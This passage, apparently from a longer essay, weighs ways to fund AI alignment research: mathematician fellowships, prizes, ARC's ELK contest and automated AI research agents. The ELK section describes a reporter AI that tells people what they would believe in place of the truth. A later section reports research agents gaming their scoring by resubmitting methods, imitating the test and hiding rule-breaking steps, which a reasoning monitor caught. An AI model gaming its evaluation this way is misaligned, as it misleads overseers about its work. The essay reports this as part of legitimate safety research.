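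The paper examines human error, but there is also a wider gap between its theorem and today's systems. The robot in the game has an explicit set of possible human preferences, with a probability for each, and aims to satisfy whichever the human actually has. Nobody knows how to train a language model to have that aim reliably.

Leading researchers disagree about how much such results contribute. Russell based his book *Human Compatible* (2019) on the idea that machines should be uncertain about what people want. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on MIRI's website that its researchers had tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off without trying to be. A funder who paid $5 million for the off-switch theorem could be certain that it was true but would still have to decide whose opinion of its value to trust.

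Even so, a proof leaves the reviewer less to judge. Lean can check the logic, so the reviewer can spend the two weeks on the definitions and assumptions.

### Clever work on the wrong problem

Bad work by an unknown researcher does little harm, because few people read it. Colbourn worries that fellows might produce research that looks clever, and that everybody feels obliged to take seriously, but that has nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe. He admits that his plan makes this more likely, because it doesn't select people for knowledge of alignment or interest in it. But he thinks the problem is urgent enough to accept a good deal of "fake" research in exchange for more of the best real research. He would also ask fellows to keep Yudkowsky's list in mind.

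Whether this is a good bargain depends on the reviewers. Suppose the field produces 100 papers a year, one of which makes real progress, and a busy researcher reads 50 of them at random. The researcher has a 50% chance of reading the one that matters. New money then pays for another 1,000 papers, including one more that makes real progress. The field now makes twice as much progress, but the researcher's chance of reading at least one of the important papers falls to about 9%. Yudkowsky predicts that good work will be drowned out in this way.

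Suppose a reviewer looks at every paper first, recommends 80% of the important ones and mistakenly recommends 10% of the rest. That leaves about 111 papers, and 50 chosen from them at random will include 0.7 important ones on average, compared with 0.5 before the money arrived. So a fairly careless reviewer is enough to make Colbourn's bargain worthwhile. Reviewing all 1,100 papers would take 42 years at two weeks each, but about half a year at an hour each. The bargain therefore depends on whether an experienced person can be that accurate after an hour with each paper, which nobody has shown.

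The example assumes that people choose what to read at random or on a reviewer's advice. In practice they would read a Fields medallist's papers first, and students looking for a subject might follow the medallist's example. Supporters of the proposal count this attention as a benefit, and Colbourn expects large grants to raise the status of alignment and draw in many more clever people. But some of those people would take up the fellow's questions, and their talent would be wasted if those were the wrong questions. This risk is more serious because a field that expects dangerous systems within a few years has little time to change course.

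A funder could limit the influence of reputation by asking reviewers to assess the fellows' papers alongside other people's, with the authors' names removed. Reviewers might still recognise a famous mathematician's style, but they would at least have to justify their judgments without relying on the name.

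## Would the same money do more if spent another way?

A funder who doubts that anyone could judge a famous fellow's work could spend the $10 million in other ways. Most of these also require someone to state the problem clearly, which is a difficulty with the fellowship too.

### Younger and less famous people

Colbourn would ideally recruit mathematicians who will win the biggest prizes but haven't yet. Past winners tend to be older, and he thinks they may adapt less easily to a new subject, although their technical knowledge could more than make up for that. He also passes on a suggestion to approach the doctoral students of prizewinners, especially prizewinners who take very few. The funder would then benefit from the prizewinner's judgement of talent without paying for it.

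In reply to P., Zerner also suggested starting with far less prestigious people, who should be easier to reach and perhaps to convince. If enough of them took up the problem, more prestigious people might notice. Christiano and Garrabrant both took up alignment when they were young, though it is easier to identify such people in hindsight.

One LessWrong commenter, who had used Tao's name to mean any brilliant mathematician, came to prefer hiring many researchers over a few brilliant ones. The commenter proposed hiring a great many doctoral students, promising 80% of them research jobs of three to five years, and 80% of those permanent posts. The commenter argued that brilliant mathematicians care less about money than about having a secure job before they are 35, citing France, which still matters in mathematics although it pays its researchers badly.

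Job security would cost far more than the training. For 100 students, a four-year doctorate at an assumed $60,000 a year costs $24 million. Four years in a temporary job for 80 of them, at $100,000 a year, costs $32 million, and 30 years in a permanent post for 64 of them, at $150,000 a year, costs $288 million. That comes to $344 million for 2,640 researcher-years. At these rates, $10 million pays for about three students and 77 researcher-years, nearly twice the 40 researcher-years it buys at $250,000 each.

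But only about 25 of those 77 years fall within the first decade, the period that worries Colbourn. The funder would also owe most of the money only if the world got through that decade safely, so the promise looks cheap for now. Students would have little reason to believe the promise unless the funder set the money aside at the start.

### Small prizes

Anyone can compete for a prize, so the funder does not have to guess who has the right kind of ability. The organisers still have to attract entrants and read what they send. The AI Alignment Prize received 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on the Alignment Forum. Its organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run. One forum user noticed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment. A winner replied that they had developed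 their entry in their spare time while researching molecule design. Still, the prize seems to have rewarded mostly people who were already interested in alignment.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The AI may know this, and its developers want to train a "reporter" to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is there.

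People can check the reporter only in cases they understand themselves. In all of these, a reporter that gives the true answer says the same thing as one that gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe, so training on those cases cannot distinguish the two.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already published, so that ARC had to think of a new one to break it. A sufficiently promising idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000.

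One idea, which ARC credited to Sam Marks, was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. Putting it up takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses the movement. An honest reporter gives almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. The imitator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", so developers could penalise abrupt switches.

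ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter would then switch abruptly too, and the penalty might favour the imitator.

Marks won $20,000 in the first round, which drew 30 proposals from 25 people, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in total and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

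Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had not expected so many people to converge on the same ideas. In a few weeks, outsiders retraced much of what the specialists had done but did not get much further. That is mildly discouraging for the hope that clever newcomers will bring new ideas, although no Fields medallist is known to have entered.

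ARC wanted new ideas, but it also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. One participant later wrote that the main benefit had been learning ARC's method, in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case that breaks it. Jacob Hilton, who was already an AI researcher when he won two of the first-round prizes, was working at ARC by 2024.

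ARC's contest cost $274,000, little more than employing one researcher for a year, not counting the time ARC spent reading the entries. If each proposal took 20 hours, ARC received about two years of work. ARC admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct its mistakes.

Contest entries are much easier to mark when a computer can do it. ARC Prize, an unrelated contest with a similar name, tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles. It received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, and nobody won the grand prize because the best system scored only 24% on the hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025). Computer scoring meant nobody had to argue over who had won, though a safety funder would not want to copy the contest's subject, since it rewards more capable AI.

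### Prizes of $100 million and more

In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation associated with effective altruism, spent about 16 hours estimating how much research a giant alignment prize would attract. The researcher used the Millennium Prizes as a comparison, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. Another organisation had estimated that people had spent a million hours on one of these problems, whether P equals NP, and the researcher multiplied that figure by seven to get a total for all seven.

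The middle guess was that an alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work as the Millennium Prizes, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, more than twice the $2,500 an hour of Colbourn's $5 million fellowship. If a $100 million prize attracted as much work, it would cost $570 an hour. The researcher gave a 5% chance that the $100 million prize would attract ten times as many hours, at $57 each.

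These are guesses multiplied together, as the researcher admitted, and they probably overstate the prize's effect. P versus NP was famous before anyone offered money for it, and many of the people who worked on it would have done so anyway. The researcher later lowered the assessment slightly, partly because the Millennium Prizes have a prestige among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack.

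In its evaluation of the prize, Rethink Priorities thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a question worth a billion dollars. Successful prizes, such as the rewards the British government once offered for finding a ship's longitude, have often been for engineering problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. The study also considered that very large salaries might be better. The best argument for Colbourn's fellowship over a prize is that a salary buys something close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of optional attention.

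Under the scheme that trevor relayed, 100 leading researchers would receive $1 million each and compete for a further $100 million. This would pay for full-time work and give the researchers a reason to continue. Even if they all failed, it would cost $100 million, the same as 400 ordinary researcher-years. Someone would still have to decide whether an entrant had solved alignment.

An odder version appears in the LessWrong post *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, which proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. They would share another $100 million if they found a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. They are expected to fail, and the hope is that they will then take the problem seriously.

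Commenters expected a thousand researchers to claim success. One pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both know the subject thoroughly, had never agreed on whether one of Christiano's proposals was promising. Another suggested appointing judges whose majority verdict would be final and who would tell entrants beforehand what would count as progress. Companies would also hate to lose staff for three months, so someone proposed staggering the leave over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time.

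Another commenter thought that ten hours of honest conversation would have a decent chance of persuading a researcher who had not thought much about the question. At $125 an hour, ten hours with each of the thousand would cost $1.25 million, about one eight-hundredth of the stunt's price. The conversations would probably work less well on people who had already said they were sceptical.

### Paying people to write the problems

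Prizes keep failing because they lack a good question, so a funder might instead pay people to formulate one. Mathematicians will work on a problem for free if it is interesting enough, and Aaronson had asked for that kind of problem. Colbourn hoped that a large, prestigious offer would lead candidates to find their own problems, but suggested paying people to formulate them as a fallback, and thought the university hosting the fellowship could do this as part of its job.

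When forum users first discussed making Tao an offer, one of them consulted someone at MIRI, who thought AI safety had no good mathematical questions ready for anyone to work on. Levine's survey has made this less true by providing many questions, but people also need to know which ones matter. Rethink Priorities relayed an estimate that zero to five people worldwide were seriously comparing alignment research programmes to see which were most valuable.

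Its own tests for a prize question were that nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people it is meant to attract should like it, and somebody highly sceptical of such prizes should have tried to pick it apart. An organiser of earlier contests had found that people took part more readily when the topic was already within mainstream research, and advised waiting until a widely cited paper had formally stated the problem.

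For $10 million, a funder could employ 20 people full-time for two years to write and compare alignment problems. Their work would be less likely to solve a problem directly than a year of a brilliant fellow's time. But anyone could use the problems they wrote, including the funder of a later fellowship, who could give a specific one to a mathematician like Terence Tao.

The weakness of hiring 20 people to write problems is that writing a good problem can be harder than solving it. Senior alignment researchers are best able to do it, but they are already short of time, so the 20 hires might spend two years producing questions that nobody important wants to answer. A leading mathematician might be more useful writing problems than solving them.

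### Buying research from AI systems

Solving well-posed problems has become much cheaper since Colbourn wrote. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. When it introduced the hardest tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

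On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). At two weeks a paper, a mathematician would need nearly 28 years to review all 722.

Alignment also involves work outside mathematics, and Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models can do some of it. Earlier in 2026, it reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader test that followed in August.

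They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and leaking private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small language model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

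The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model got 60% on a test before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed three-quarters of the gap to a perfect result. Each agent worked on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is based on their product, so an agent that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. This stopped agents from concentrating on the easiest test. Chen and colleagues used another test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement was real.

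The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten problems. Methods developed on the small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers then asked 28 people, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in computing charges for the model, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour.

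| Research | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| $1 billion prize, middle estimate (Rethink Priorities) | $5,700 |
| Colbourn's $5 million fellow | $2,500 |
| $100 million prize, middle estimate (Rethink Priorities) | $570 |
| Human researcher (Chen and colleagues) | $150 |
| Ordinary alignment researcher at $250,000 a year | $125 |
| Claude agent (Chen and colleagues) | $4 |

Hours spent on different kinds of research are not equally valuable, and the comparison between people and agents was lopsided. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' winning result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the six human proposals averaged 20%. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues say that this was not a direct comparison, and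 Anthropic sells the system that won.

A monitor checked 1,601 transcripts and found agents trying to cheat in 2.4% of them. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor could catch this because the agents' misbehaviour still tends to show in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

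Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, using just over 2,000 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training, and the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that the researchers did not measure.

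The result matters less for the fellowship than it first appears, because Chen and colleagues chose problems where a test can show whether a method works. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, including ELK. A funder who put 10,000 agents on ELK would get 10,000 proposals like the entries to ARC's contest, with no way to score whether the reporters they describe are honest.

They also started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, which did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So a mathematician who spent the year suggesting methods for measurable problems would probably be wasting their time. In the experiment, people still chose which failures to study and built the tests.

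A leading mathematician could plausibly contribute most by formulating definitions, which Levine's question about singular learning theory and the problem of logical counterfactuals both still need. Leading mathematicians would also be well suited to judging machine-written mathematics, since Lean cannot check whether a theorem's definitions capture the intended idea. Being a famous mathematician helps least in choosing which problems matter for safety, because that depends on knowing how AI systems go wrong.

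If these are the scarce skills, cheap AI labour makes people who have them more valuable, because one good definition could give thousands of agents work to do. A funder might then spend less on the mathematician's fee and more on computing. At Anthropic's rate, $1 million buys 250,000 agent-hours. The advantage may not last, because Tao's own group at UCLA is trying to build a system that poses mathematical questions as well as answering them.

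### Making cleverer people

Some pessimists about alignment believe that no living genius is good enough to solve it, and would rather use genetics to produce people who are. Clinics can already test embryos, and parents could choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence, but the gain would be small. If a test explained 10% of the variation in IQ, the best of ten embryos would be expected to score about five points above their average. A one-in-a-million person scores about 71 points above the population average.

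Advocates of genetic enhancement therefore place more hope in changing many genes at once, which nobody has shown to be safe. Raising IQ would also improve alignment ability only to the extent that the two are correlated. A child born in 2028 who progressed as quickly as Terence Tao would not finish a doctorate until 2048. Enhancement is an alternative to the fellowship only for someone who expects the world to have decades, and the people most frightened of AI usually don't expect that unless somebody stops its development first.

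### Slowing AI down

Colbourn moved towards that view between finishing his proposal in 2022 and publishing it. In the 2022 text, he wanted to "throw all we have" at both research and governance, and thought a moratorium would be the harder of the two to achieve. By the time he published it, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. He welcomed Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and an open letter calling for a pause, and put a global moratorium ahead of his own fellowship.

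Colbourn postponed the idea of funding mathematicians rather than abandoning it. Replying to the Oxford graduate who had offered a year's work for $250,000, he wrote that the world should get a moratorium in place and then concentrate on a "Manhattan Project" for alignment. He had also become more sceptical that a research gamble would succeed, partly because time was shorter and partly because making superintelligent AI safe might be impossible. If it is impossible, no fellow can solve the problem, and the only remaining option is to prevent anyone from building such a system.

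A delay, like the fellowship, can be valued in researcher-years. If 1,000 people work on alignment, each year of delay adds 1,000 researcher-years, although somebody still has to pay their salaries. To match the 40 researcher-years that $10 million buys directly, a campaign would need to delay dangerous AI by 0.04 years on average, or about two weeks, which is equivalent to a 1% chance of a four-year halt.

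Nobody can show that a particular $10 million would buy a 1% chance of delaying AI development. Governments and companies with far more money want development to continue, and a halt that applied to only some of them could give the others the lead, as P. feared would happen if DeepMind stopped alone. The extra time is also worth less if alignment researchers need more powerful systems to learn from, as Aaronson's reasons for joining the field suggest.

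These uses of the money overlap. Colbourn would have let fellows work on governance or strategy as well as technical research, and eminent mathematicians may be better at persuading people of the danger than at removing it. However, the Fellows of the Royal Society who signed the letter on existential risk were not paid to sign.
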